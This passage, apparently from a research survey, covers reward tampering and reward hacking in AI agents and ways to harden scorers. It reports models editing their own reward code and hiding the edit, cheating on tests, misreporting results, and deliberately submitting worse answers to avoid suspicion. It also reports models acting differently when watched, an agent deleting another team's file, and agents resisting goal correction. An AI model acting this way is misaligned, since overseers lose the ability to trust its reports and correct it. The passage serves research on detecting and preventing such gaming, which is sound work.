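Alex Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, also from 2022, disputes that starting point. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and that a trained agent generally doesn't try to obtain reward itself. If a robot earns reward for putting away trash, training makes it better at recognizing trash and more likely to go and get it. If the robot never covered its camera during training, training never strengthened that behaviour. The robot may later understand that covering the camera would produce a high reward, but this gives it no reason to do so unless it already cares about reward. Turner adds that people, whose brains also learn from reward, mostly don't set out to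 maximize it.

Africa and Ting's results don't address this objection, because their proof is about the best policy rather than the one training produces, and their self-grading experiment rewarded tampering directly.

One reply to Turner is that agents can discover tampering through exploration. If an agent accidentally covers its lens in one of every 100,000 attempts, it will almost certainly do so at least once in a million attempts, and each time the reward will strengthen the behaviour. Osei's cleaning agent found the rug this way. But one accident barely changes a policy, so the agent has to repeat the behaviour often enough for the updates to add up. The reply therefore works well for tampering that takes one easy action, but much less well when tampering takes twenty unusual actions, because an agent would rarely complete them all by accident.

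An agent that plans with a learned model can discover tampering without first doing it by accident. Its model only has to be good enough to predict that putting a paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens will bring a reward of 1. Cohen and colleagues describe this kind of agent, so for planners the dispute depends on their third assumption, about which model of reward the agent learns.

A third possibility applies to agents without a separate planner. Training strengthens the reasoning behind an action as well as the action itself. "Put the trash away" and "work out what earns reward here, then do it" lead to the same behaviour in most of training, but the second earns more reward wherever the scorer makes a mistake. Training could therefore strengthen reward-seeking while the agent is still doing the task honestly, and the agent would first tamper when a good opportunity came up. Turner's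 point still applies, since training can only strengthen reasoning that already occurs sometimes.

A small robot policy with no concept of a scorer probably never reasons this way, and Turner's account seems right for it. Language models are different because they are trained on text about reinforcement learning, unit tests and grading before their own reinforcement learning starts. Most of the evidence comes from language models.

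### From flattery to editing the reward code

Denison and colleagues ran the first experiment to look for this kind of generalization, summarized in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024). They trained a language model on a series of tasks it could game, each through worse behaviour than the last. In the earliest, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. Finally, they placed the model in a setting it was never trained on, where it could edit a copy of its own training code, including the part that computed its reward.

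The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. In seven of those, it also altered a file to hide what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times, so the difference can't plausibly be chance.

Adding standard harmlessness training did not significantly change the rate of reward tampering. Training the model to stop flattering users reduced tampering substantially, but the model still tampered more often than one never trained on the gameable tasks.

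This is evidence against a strong version of Turner's argument, that an agent never rewarded for tampering with its reward will not start. But editing a reward function is similar to editing a checklist, so the model may have learned something as simple as "change the file that decides how the work looks" rather than to care about reward. Anthropic also points out that it deliberately rewarded dishonesty in the experiment, told the model that it was in training, and gave it a hidden scratchpad for planning. It drew no conclusion about how the models of 2024 would behave in realistic settings.

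### Changing what a model believes about its scorer

Counting acts of tampering can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that tampers out of habit, and it misses reward-seekers that behave well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by defining a model as reward-seeking to the extent that changing its beliefs about what the scorer rewards changes what it does.

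To change those beliefs, the team made two copies of a model and trained each on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. The documents for the first copy describe a scorer that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python, and users who prefer ordinary for-loops. The documents for the second copy have the preferences the other way round. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. The measure is

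grader gap = (share of comprehensions in the first copy) − (share in the second copy).

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the scorer's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap. The scorer and users are given opposing preferences because a model that learned only that the scorer likes comprehensions might use more of them, believing that users like them too. The team also kept the preferences out of the prompt, where a capable model might disbelieve them or take them for a test.

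The measure gave the expected results on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. That version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the scorer and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model showed the largest gap in favour of the party it had learned to please.

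The main experiment used checkpoints, or saved versions, from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in favour of the scorer, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, tended to grow during the run. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents instead set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so later checkpoints hadn't simply become more obedient to everybody.

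The team's full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a more worrying version. The model has to promise a supervisor it won't use a certain tool, then finds it can't finish the task without that tool. One copy of the model believes the scorer rewards finishing and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other believes the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

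| Checkpoint | Believes scorer rewards finishing | Believes scorer rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of these documents. Believing that the scorer rewards finishing therefore changed its behavior little, whereas believing that the scorer rewards honesty changed it almost completely. One would expect this from a model that had already learned in training that finishing tasks raises its score.

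These results are the best evidence so far that training can produce reward-seeking, but they have limits. The checkpoints had no safety training, so they differ from the o3 that people used. The definition covers both a model that pursues approval for its own sake and one that pursues it to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues also show transcripts in which a model recognizes the test and sides with the user because it expects the real scorer to reward that, so a thorough reward-seeker could have a small gap.

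The result also may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, but a single failed replication can't show which difference matters.

### When reward-seeking spreads

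Variety of training is one candidate, and a simple selection rule shows why it could matter. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of reinforcement learning raises the log-weight of a behaviour by

constant × (share of attempts that show it) × (its average advantage),

where the advantage measures how much better those attempts score than others at the same task. The team behind the report fitted the constant on one training run. The matching equation for reward then predicted the gains from each part of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains.

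Suppose an agent trains on 100 kinds of task, with one batch for each. Every task has its own useful habit, which appears in half of the attempts at that task and nowhere else. Reasoning about the scorer has the same advantage and appears in 0.5% of attempts at every task. Each habit gains 0.5 units from its one batch. The reasoning gains 0.005 units from each of the 100 batches, which also comes to 0.5. With 1,000 kinds of task and the same starting shares, the reasoning would gain ten times as much as any one habit.

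*Physics of RL*, a post with a toy model of this competition, reaches a similar conclusion. More varied training can offset the effect of making reward-seeking reasoning rarer at the start, and the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. But my numbers above would be irrelevant if lessons about the scorer on one task didn't carry over to the next. The main thing the toy calculations leave out is how far those lessons carry over in large models.

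*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, states this reasoning more formally. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, breaks down the change in how common a trait is into the training pressures that cause it, and the team checked it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

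That prediction is awkward because varied training is also the usual cure for narrow shortcuts. If an agent has learned to run to the right because the coin was always there, moving the coin during training will break the habit. But this won't correct an agent that works out what the scorer rewards, because that agent will do well wherever the coin is.

### How often current models cheat

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than most of their rivals. Gray Swan, a company that specializes in safety tests, publishes results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the benchmark's 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats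 its purpose, and overstepping a limit. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

The table gives the average cheating rate over the 25 scenarios for seven of the 20 models. The Claude figures come from 何 (2026), *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下*, and the Gemini 3.8 Flash figure comes from Faisal.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
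|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A low average cheating rate doesn't rule out frequent cheating in a particular scenario. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that a model cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others.

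In another sign of improvement, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But two months earlier, the UK AI Security Institute had tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

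Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's benchmark, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a different one.

Other agents' behavior also affects whether an agent cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

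### Why honest behaviour doesn't settle the matter

A reward-seeker that expects the scorer to catch it has no reason to cheat. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.7, an unnoticed cheat earns 1, and a cheat that the scorer catches earns 0. If the agent thinks the scorer catches cheats with probability p, it expects cheating to earn 1 − p on average, which beats honest work only when p is below 0.3. When p is above 0.3, the reward-seeker behaves the same way as a model that wants to do the task. Better scorers in training would lower cheating rates in both kinds of model.

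Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could write the expected test answers straight into its code but solves the problem properly because it reasons that a scorer would probably notice. That model is reward-seeking but does not hack its reward. The boat that circled the lagoon did hack its reward, but it was not reward-seeking because it had no concept of a scorer.

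Some evidence suggests that the difference matters for current models. On a task designed to tempt models into taking a shortcut, peralice found that Fable 5.2 took one in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 may behave better when it thinks somebody is watching. It may also have read the line as a hint that shortcuts weren't welcome, which a well-meaning model could do. The test took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

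The same post contains a more concrete warning about low rates. When peralice looked through attempts that an automated judge had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations were convincing enough that the judge seemed to be wrong. The code showed that the judge was right and that the model had misreported the numbers its solution used. A judge that relied on the explanations would have counted those attempts as honest. Højmark and colleagues cite a related case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

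Frequent cheating doesn't prove reward-seeking either. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. An agent concerned only with its score should have avoided a method it had just seen fail, so imitation probably explains a good part of the result. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that the misbehaviour of current models is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly looks like an effort to score well.

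A cheating rate is still useful to know, because deleting a user's files does the same harm whatever the agent was pursuing. To find out what it was pursuing, researchers have to change what it believes about the scorer while holding everything else fixed. They ran that test on the o3 checkpoints before any safety training, so the results can't show whether safety training removes reward-seeking or only teaches a model which behaviour scores well.

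## Making the scorer harder to fool

Reward gaming depends on mistakes by the scorer, so one remedy is to reduce those mistakes. This helps whether an agent pursues the score deliberately or only drifts towards whatever scores well. Most methods retrain the scorer or change its instructions, and a few give it more evidence.

### Tuning the instruction

The easiest change is to reword the question put to the scorer. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B judged whether a simulated robot arm had completed its task, and its answer was used as the reward. In a nut-assembly task, the VLM often answered yes while the arm was still picking up the nut. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the arm never completed the task.

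Their method, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction before training starts. In simulation it needs only three successful demonstrations, with labels for the moment of success. A program cuts each demonstration of T frames into T clips, the first containing one frame, the second two, and so on, so that many clips show an unfinished attempt. A second VLM looks at clips the scorer got wrong and proposes a new instruction. The program keeps the new instruction if it raises

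(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted),

and repeats this 100 times.

The weight of 0.01 makes avoiding false positives count far more than recognizing successes. An instruction that makes the scorer reject everything gets 1.00, the same as one that makes it accept every success and 1% of the failures. The search rarely recovered after finding a reject-everything instruction, so the team ran it ten times per task and kept the best result.

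In a task where the arm moves a can, the original instruction led the scorer to accept every finished clip and 26.1% of the unfinished ones. With the tuned instruction, it accepted none of the unfinished clips but only 68.8% of the finished ones. The search for a tuned instruction used these same clips, so errors may be more common on new attempts. Tuned instructions mostly describe what to look for, such as "the nut (a gray circular object)". One described a blue stick as red, which was apparently how the stick looked to the VLM when it was near the gripper.

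The robots learned better from the tuned scorer. On four simulated tasks, including nut assembly, success rates rose by up to 40%. On a physical arm that had to put a lid on a pot, training with the tuned instruction worked about as well as training with a hand-written success test. After about 100 episodes, the arm's success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

However, every failure in the tuning data is the early part of a successful demonstration, so no clip shows the arm dropping the can or moving the wrong object. The search therefore does not select for an instruction that catches wrong-drawer failures. *CriticHack* flagged those failures with its check before training and removed them with its re-rendered reward. Gumbsch and colleagues also warn that an instruction tuned on so few demonstrations may stop working if the visual conditions change.

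### Training on false successes

A scorer can learn more from real failures. Sun and colleagues' OSReward benchmark showed that judges readily accept failed computer-use runs, and the team also trained two judges, called OS-Shepherd, to reject them. People had spent about 800 hours labelling the benchmark's runs, so the team used verdicts from strong VLM judges as training labels instead. They collected 321,631 verdicts and kept a run only if the judges were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest disagreed.

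This left about 96,600 training examples, each with a judge's written reasoning. The team used these examples to fine-tune Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 35 billion parameters, then used reinforcement learning on false successes that the fine-tuned judge recognized on some tries but not others. The table compares the judges before and after both stages.

| Judge | Failures accepted, full set | Successes accepted, full set | Failures accepted, hard subset | Successes accepted, hard subset |
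|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.1% | 98.9% | 85.9% | 97.7% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 14.0% | 86.6% | 42.4% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25.5% | 92.4% | 63.1% | 83.7% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 13.8% | 85.0% | 39.9% | 68.6% |

Part of the change comes from both judges becoming stricter, since they now reject more successes too. But the smaller judge also became better at telling successes from failures. The average of its accuracy on successes and on failures rose from 79.4% to 86.3% on the full set, and from 55.9% to 61.9% on the hard subset. If an agent succeeds in 10% of its runs, failures would make up 59% of the runs the smaller judge accepts, down from 78% before training.

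OS-Shepherd-9B is also cheap to run. Judging the full set costs $1.36, and a modest training run that needs 51,200 verdicts would cost about $68, compared with $2,300 using GPT-5.5.

The training labels limit what the judges can learn. Requiring the strong judges to agree removes runs on which they differ, but not runs that they all get wrong. If every strong judge accepts a kind of failure, OS-Shepherd learns to accept it too. The evaluation also uses recorded runs, so it can't show which errors an agent would find while training against the judge.

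### Correcting for known error rates

A designer who knows how often a judge errs can correct the reward without changing the judge. As before, let f be the probability that the judge accepts a failed run and g the probability that it rejects a successful one. Let r\* be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let v be the verdict, also 1 or 0. The average verdict is f for failures and 1 − g for successes, so in both cases

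average of v = f + (1 − f − g) × r\*.

Solving for r\* suggests the corrected reward

(v − f) / (1 − f − g),

which works as long as f + g is less than 1. With f = 0.2 and g = 0.1, an accepted run earns 1.14 and a rejected run earns −0.29. A failed run then averages 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29, which is 0 apart from rounding, and a successful run averages 1. Single rewards are still noisy, but their averages are right.

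Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied this correction to UI-TARS, an agent that operates a desktop by clicking and typing. Their judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, received only the instruction and the final screenshot. They estimated f and g for each operating system on tasks kept out of training. They trained a separate agent for each system, and the table shows how often each agent succeeded on one benchmark for its system.

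| Reward used in training | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original agent) | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Raw verdict | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected verdict | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Agents trained on the corrected reward had an average success rate 12.6 points higher than the original agent and 5.1 points higher than agents trained on raw verdicts. When a single agent trained on all three systems, the correction added only 1.6 points.

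The correction's benefit is surprising. With fixed f and g, every accepted run earns one fixed reward and every rejected run another. This stretches and shifts the reward scale, but a policy whose runs the judge accepts more often still earns more. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such a change makes no difference to policy gradient methods in expectation, although it can affect training in practice. The improvement may therefore come from the size of the updates or from the penalty for rejected runs. Some of it may be chance, since they report a single success rate for each condition.

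This also explains why the correction can't stop an agent from exploiting an error. Suppose the judge accepts every run that ends with the word "Saved" on the screen, whether or not the agent saved the file. An agent that fakes the message gets a reward of 1.14 every time, while an agent that saves the file without displaying the message averages 1 because the judge sometimes rejects its runs. Faking the message still gets the higher reward, as it did before the correction.

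The estimate of f also goes out of date. It is an average over calibration runs, few of which would contain a faked message. As the agent learns to fake the message more often, the true f rises towards 1, but the reward formula still uses 0.2. Random errors don't cause this problem because the agent can't make them more common. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that error rates may shift during training and suggest estimating them separately for each type of task. Separate estimates would help when judges find some applications harder than others, but not when the agent can trigger the error within a task.

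### Looking for errors before the policy does

Adversarial training searches for inputs that a scorer misreads and adds them to its training data. Most of this work is on text. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. It earns

(target's score) − λ × (second reward model's score)

for an answer, provided the target scores that answer above its average for ordinary answers. The weight λ is usually greater than 1. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that the target scores highly and the second model scores very low. It succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, which gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle.

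Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models could train against the hardened scorers for three times as many steps without reward hacking. (By contrast, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model fixed and train a separate auditor to recognize answers that exploit it.)

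The method needs no new human labels because it assumes the second model is right whenever the two strongly disagree. The attacker gets little reward for an answer that both models overrate, so errors the models share are likely to remain.

A scorer that withstands one attack may fail against another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this on reward models and models that rank search results. Their attacks included misspelling words, swapping words to raise the score and inserting unrelated sentences. For most attacks, they trained the scorer with a penalty whenever an altered text outscored the original.

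Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others. Combining methods worked better, sometimes even beating a single method against the attack it targeted. Language models trained with the resulting scorers also showed less reward hacking. Tamber and colleagues caution that a weak attack can make a scorer look sturdier than it is. For the word and character edits, their search tried 256 changes per step for up to 512 steps. Checking a scorer with a few hand-made examples may therefore miss weaknesses, because a policy in training may try far more.

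### Flattening the score

Some methods for training image generators follow the scorer's gradient, which gives the change in pixels that would raise the score fastest. This can lead the generator to tiny changes that raise the score without improving the picture. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, replace the score of an image x with the lowest score nearby:

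flattened r(x) = minimum of r(x + ε) over all changes ε smaller than ρ.

Nobody can check every nearby image, so the RSA-FT method takes one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest and scores the result. An image that scores 0.9 but falls to 0.4 after a barely visible change counts as 0.4, so it ranks below one that falls from 0.7 to 0.65. RSA-FT also makes a similar worst-case change to the generator's weights, and it doesn't require retraining the scorer.

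The table shows one of the larger improvements, for Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with AlignProp. HPSv2.1 measures the reward used in training, and the other two scorers are outside checks.

| Generator | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Ordinary training raised the first score but lowered PickScore, a mild sign of reward hacking. With flattening, all three scores rose. But flattening also brought a much larger gain on the training reward, so it may simply have made the optimization work better. Kim and Sim acknowledge that the outside scorers are imperfect substitutes for people and that their 17-person study was too small to settle the question.

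Flattening should help with errors that a slight change to the picture would undo. It is unlikely to fix LLaVA's reading of a misspelled number as a count of turtles, because large letters remain legible after small changes to the pixels. Such changes also wouldn't alter which drawer a robot opens in a video, so flattening is unlikely to correct a scorer that rewards opening the wrong one.

### Several scorers instead of one

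An ensemble combines the outputs of several scorers, usually by averaging them. Suppose each scorer's error has a part common to all of them, with variance c, and a part of its own, with variance v. If the individual parts are independent, the average of n scorers has an error variance of

c + v/n.

Averaging over more scorers reduces the errors specific to each scorer, but not the errors they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a shared error doesn't affect which answer wins if it raises the scores of all answers to a question equally. An agent can still exploit shared errors that depend on the answer.

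A more cautious rule subtracts the scorers' standard deviation from their mean, so that disagreement lowers the reward. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.28, which gives a reward of 0.42. But if the same trick fools all three scorers and each gives 0.9, the standard deviation is 0 and the reward stays at 0.9.

Disagreement also predicts the quality of ordinary answers poorly. Bukharin and colleagues found that their measure of disagreement had a correlation of only −0.05 with quality for these answers, compared with −0.70 for answers generated by their attacker. A penalty for disagreement may therefore add noise early in training and help only once the policy produces unusual answers.

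*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of scorers reduced reward hacking in experiments with language models, but some kinds of hacking persisted because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalized better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single scorer. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging unbiased scorers reduces hacking, but also notes that scorers fine-tuned from one base model may develop the same flaws.

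With long training, a model can still learn to exploit an ensemble. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model practised school mathematics problems while several models judged its solutions. The reward was smoother than with one judge. Accuracy improved at first but later fell while the reward kept rising, much as happened with a single judge.

Judges of computer-use agents share errors too. Sun and colleagues found that a majority vote of the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, at several times the cost. On 99% of the runs, at least one judge in the pool was right, but this is weak evidence of what a better voting rule could achieve, because a pool with one judge that always accepts and another that always rejects would reach 100%.

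The drawer experiments suggest that the same problem affects robot scorers. Robometer and RoboReward both derive from Qwen3-VL, and training on either made wrong-drawer failures more common. Averaging their scores would probably have preserved the error.

### Judges that watch the whole run

A final screenshot may not show whether an agent carried out an earlier step. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, trained a reward model called ExeVRM on videos made from one screenshot per step. ExeVRM receives the instruction but none of the agent's reasoning or actions, so an agent can't raise its score with a confident closing report unless the report appears on the screen.

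Like RoboReward's developers, Song and colleagues created extra examples of failure by pairing successful recordings with the wrong instructions. GPT-5.2 wrote each instruction to fit the program on the screen but not what the user had done. To fit long recordings into memory, ExeVRM drops parts of the image that are uniform or haven't changed.

On 789 recordings, about half of them successes, the 8-billion-parameter version of ExeVRM was right 84.7% of the time. Seed-2.0 Pro, the best commercial model in the comparison, reached 80.3%, and the Qwen3-VL model that ExeVRM was built from reached 67.7%. Training seems to have mattered more than video. On recordings of people using Ubuntu, the base model was right 55% of the time with the final screenshot and a list of actions and 69% with the video, while ExeVRM was right 84% of the time. On macOS and Windows, the base model did about equally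 well with either kind of evidence.

ExeVRM improved on the untrained model by recognizing more successes, accepting 88% of them, up from 50%. Its precision and recall imply that it also accepted about 18% of failures overall and 28% on Android, compared with 14% overall for the untrained model. ExeVRM is better overall at separating successes from failures, but a policy has slightly more false positives to find.

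### Judges that check for themselves

Some outcomes never appear on the screen during a run, so a video of the run can't show them. For example, an agent may click "Apply" without the setting taking effect. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge called VAGEN that can use the agent's computer after the agent has finished.

VAGEN starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions that leaves out its plans and its analysis of its own progress. If that isn't enough, VAGEN looks at earlier screenshots. As a last resort, it runs commands or opens programs itself. For instance, to check whether an agent has bought a book, it can open the shop's order page, which is often much easier than making the purchase.

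Cui and colleagues tested the VAGEN judge on 361 desktop tasks, using human evaluation as the ground truth. VAGEN correctly judged 92.9% of the runs by Claude-Sonnet-4.5 and 93.4% of those by a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Another judge built on the same model as VAGEN, which received the last 15 screenshots and the full action history, correctly judged 84.7% and 85.3%. Of the weaker agent's runs that this second judge accepted, 25.2% were failures, compared with 11.5% of those VAGEN accepted.

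VAGEN's verdicts also worked better as a training reward. They raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rate from 22.4% to 34.3%, while the best alternative, an earlier judge that also probes the computer, raised it to 30.5%. Removing VAGEN's tools for acting on the computer lowered its agreement with the benchmark's own test scripts by five to six points.

Letting a judge act adds steps to each check. VAGEN took about 17 steps on average to check a run by Claude-Sonnet-4.5. A judge that acts can also change what it is checking, for example by overwriting a file, so the team barred VAGEN from actions that would alter important evidence when they wanted several verdicts on one run. Taking a majority vote under this restriction still improved accuracy.

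### When the evidence itself is false

None of these methods rules out input tampering. A scorer can interpret its observations correctly and still reward a failure if the agent has staged a false scene. For example, if the agent is supposed to protect a diamond and instead tapes a picture of one over the camera lens, a hardened scorer will recognize the diamond more reliably than a weak one and reward the agent for it.

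VAGEN faces a version of this problem because it inspects a computer that the agent has just been using. If the agent can edit files, it could write the log entry the judge will look for. With enough access, it could replace the command the judge runs. Cui and colleagues did not test agents that tried to deceive the judge in these ways.

Extra evidence makes a scorer harder to deceive. If the scorer checks the order page as well as the order confirmation, an agent would have to fake both and make them agree. The protection depends on what the agent can alter. It probably can't change an order page on the shop's own server, but faking a second file on the same computer may take only one more command.

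## Agent objectives that remove the reason to tamper

Isolating or encrypting the scorer would make tampering harder, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to find a way around most defences. They describe designs that leave the agent able to tamper with the scorer but change how it compares plans, so that tampering doesn't make a plan rank higher.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

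Let θₖ be the settings of the reward function at the present step k, and θₜ the settings at a later step t. A standard agent picks the plan with the highest expected value of

Σ R(sₜ; θₜ),

where the sum runs over future steps. Each future state counts for whatever the reward function pays by then, so changing the function can raise the total. Everitt and colleagues replace this sum with

Σ R(sₜ; θₖ).

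Under current-RF (reward function) optimization, the agent judges every future state by the reward function it has today. It can't alter today's function, because its next action comes too late, and tomorrow's function isn't used to calculate the total reward it tries to maximize. The idea is credited to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for a hypothetical program that could rewrite all of its own code.

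In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the standard agent flips the value for diamonds so that both objects give reward. The starting values are 1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond, so collecting both is worth 0, while collecting only the rock is worth 1. An agent that applies the starting values to its whole plan therefore gains nothing from the flip.

This approach works only if the agent can work out what reward its current function would assign to a future situation. It can't wait for the actual reward, because whichever function is in place by then will compute it. An agent that plans with a learned world model needs only a fairly small change, because it can predict the outcome of each plan and apply the current reward function to those predictions. It could use a learned scorer of camera images in the same way if it can predict the images well enough.

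Current-RF optimization is harder to implement in agents that don't plan with a model. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter did this in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, using a version of the gridworld where the agent can push a word that determines which objects give reward. They trained one value function to predict the number of rocks in the goal area and another to predict the number of diamonds, and the agent maximized the one that matched the current rule. A standard agent quickly learned to push the word and collected more reward, but the current-RF agent did much better at the intended task of collecting diamonds. The method relied on knowing in advance that only rocks and diamonds could be rewarded, and a designer who uses a learned scorer for video usually has no such list.

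### Planning for a changed reward function, or ignoring the change

An agent that judges plans by its current reward function still has to predict its own later actions, when it may have a different reward function. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of handling this time inconsistency (TI).

A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will follow whichever reward function it has at that time. If the user is about to correct the function so that it rewards diamonds, the agent foresees that it will stop collecting rocks and so earn less under its current reward function, which gives it a reason to prevent the correction. In the gridworld, it gathers rocks and leaves the two value squares alone, but it still tampers by walking around the user to avoid the correction.

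A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would choose all its later actions by its current reward function, even though it won't. A correction to the function therefore doesn't change the value of any plan, so the agent neither seeks nor avoids one. In the gridworld, the agent sets out to collect rocks, and the shortest route to them crosses the user's square. The user then corrects the function, and the agent gathers diamonds from then on, as intended. This result depends partly on the layout, because if the user had stood in a far corner, the agent would have had no reason to go there and would have kept collecting rocks.

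*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proved similar results for idealized agents that can rewrite their own goals. In its example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. An agent that judges each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment uses the bug. An agent that judges the future by its present goal and foresees its later behaviour doesn't, because after the change it would have no reason to play well.

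The same foresight has drawbacks even when nobody tries to correct the agent. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that such an agent may make itself stop learning if learning would change its goal, or stop exploring if exploring lowers its expected utility. The agent that ignores changes to itself is indifferent to self-modification, so it may modify itself by accident, for example by damaging its own circuits. The choice between the two designs depends on whether the designer cares more about protecting the reward function from accidents or about being able to correct it.

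Ordinary training can produce agents that resist correction. In one gridworld experiment from *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a standard agent rejected 95% of the updates to its goal. An agent whose goal was redesigned so that it would accept updates accepted 98% and rejected none.

Some learning algorithms ignore interference without any redesign. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied what agents learn when something overrides their actions, such as a supervisor who stops a robot. The algorithm Q-learning estimates the value of an action a in state s as

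Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

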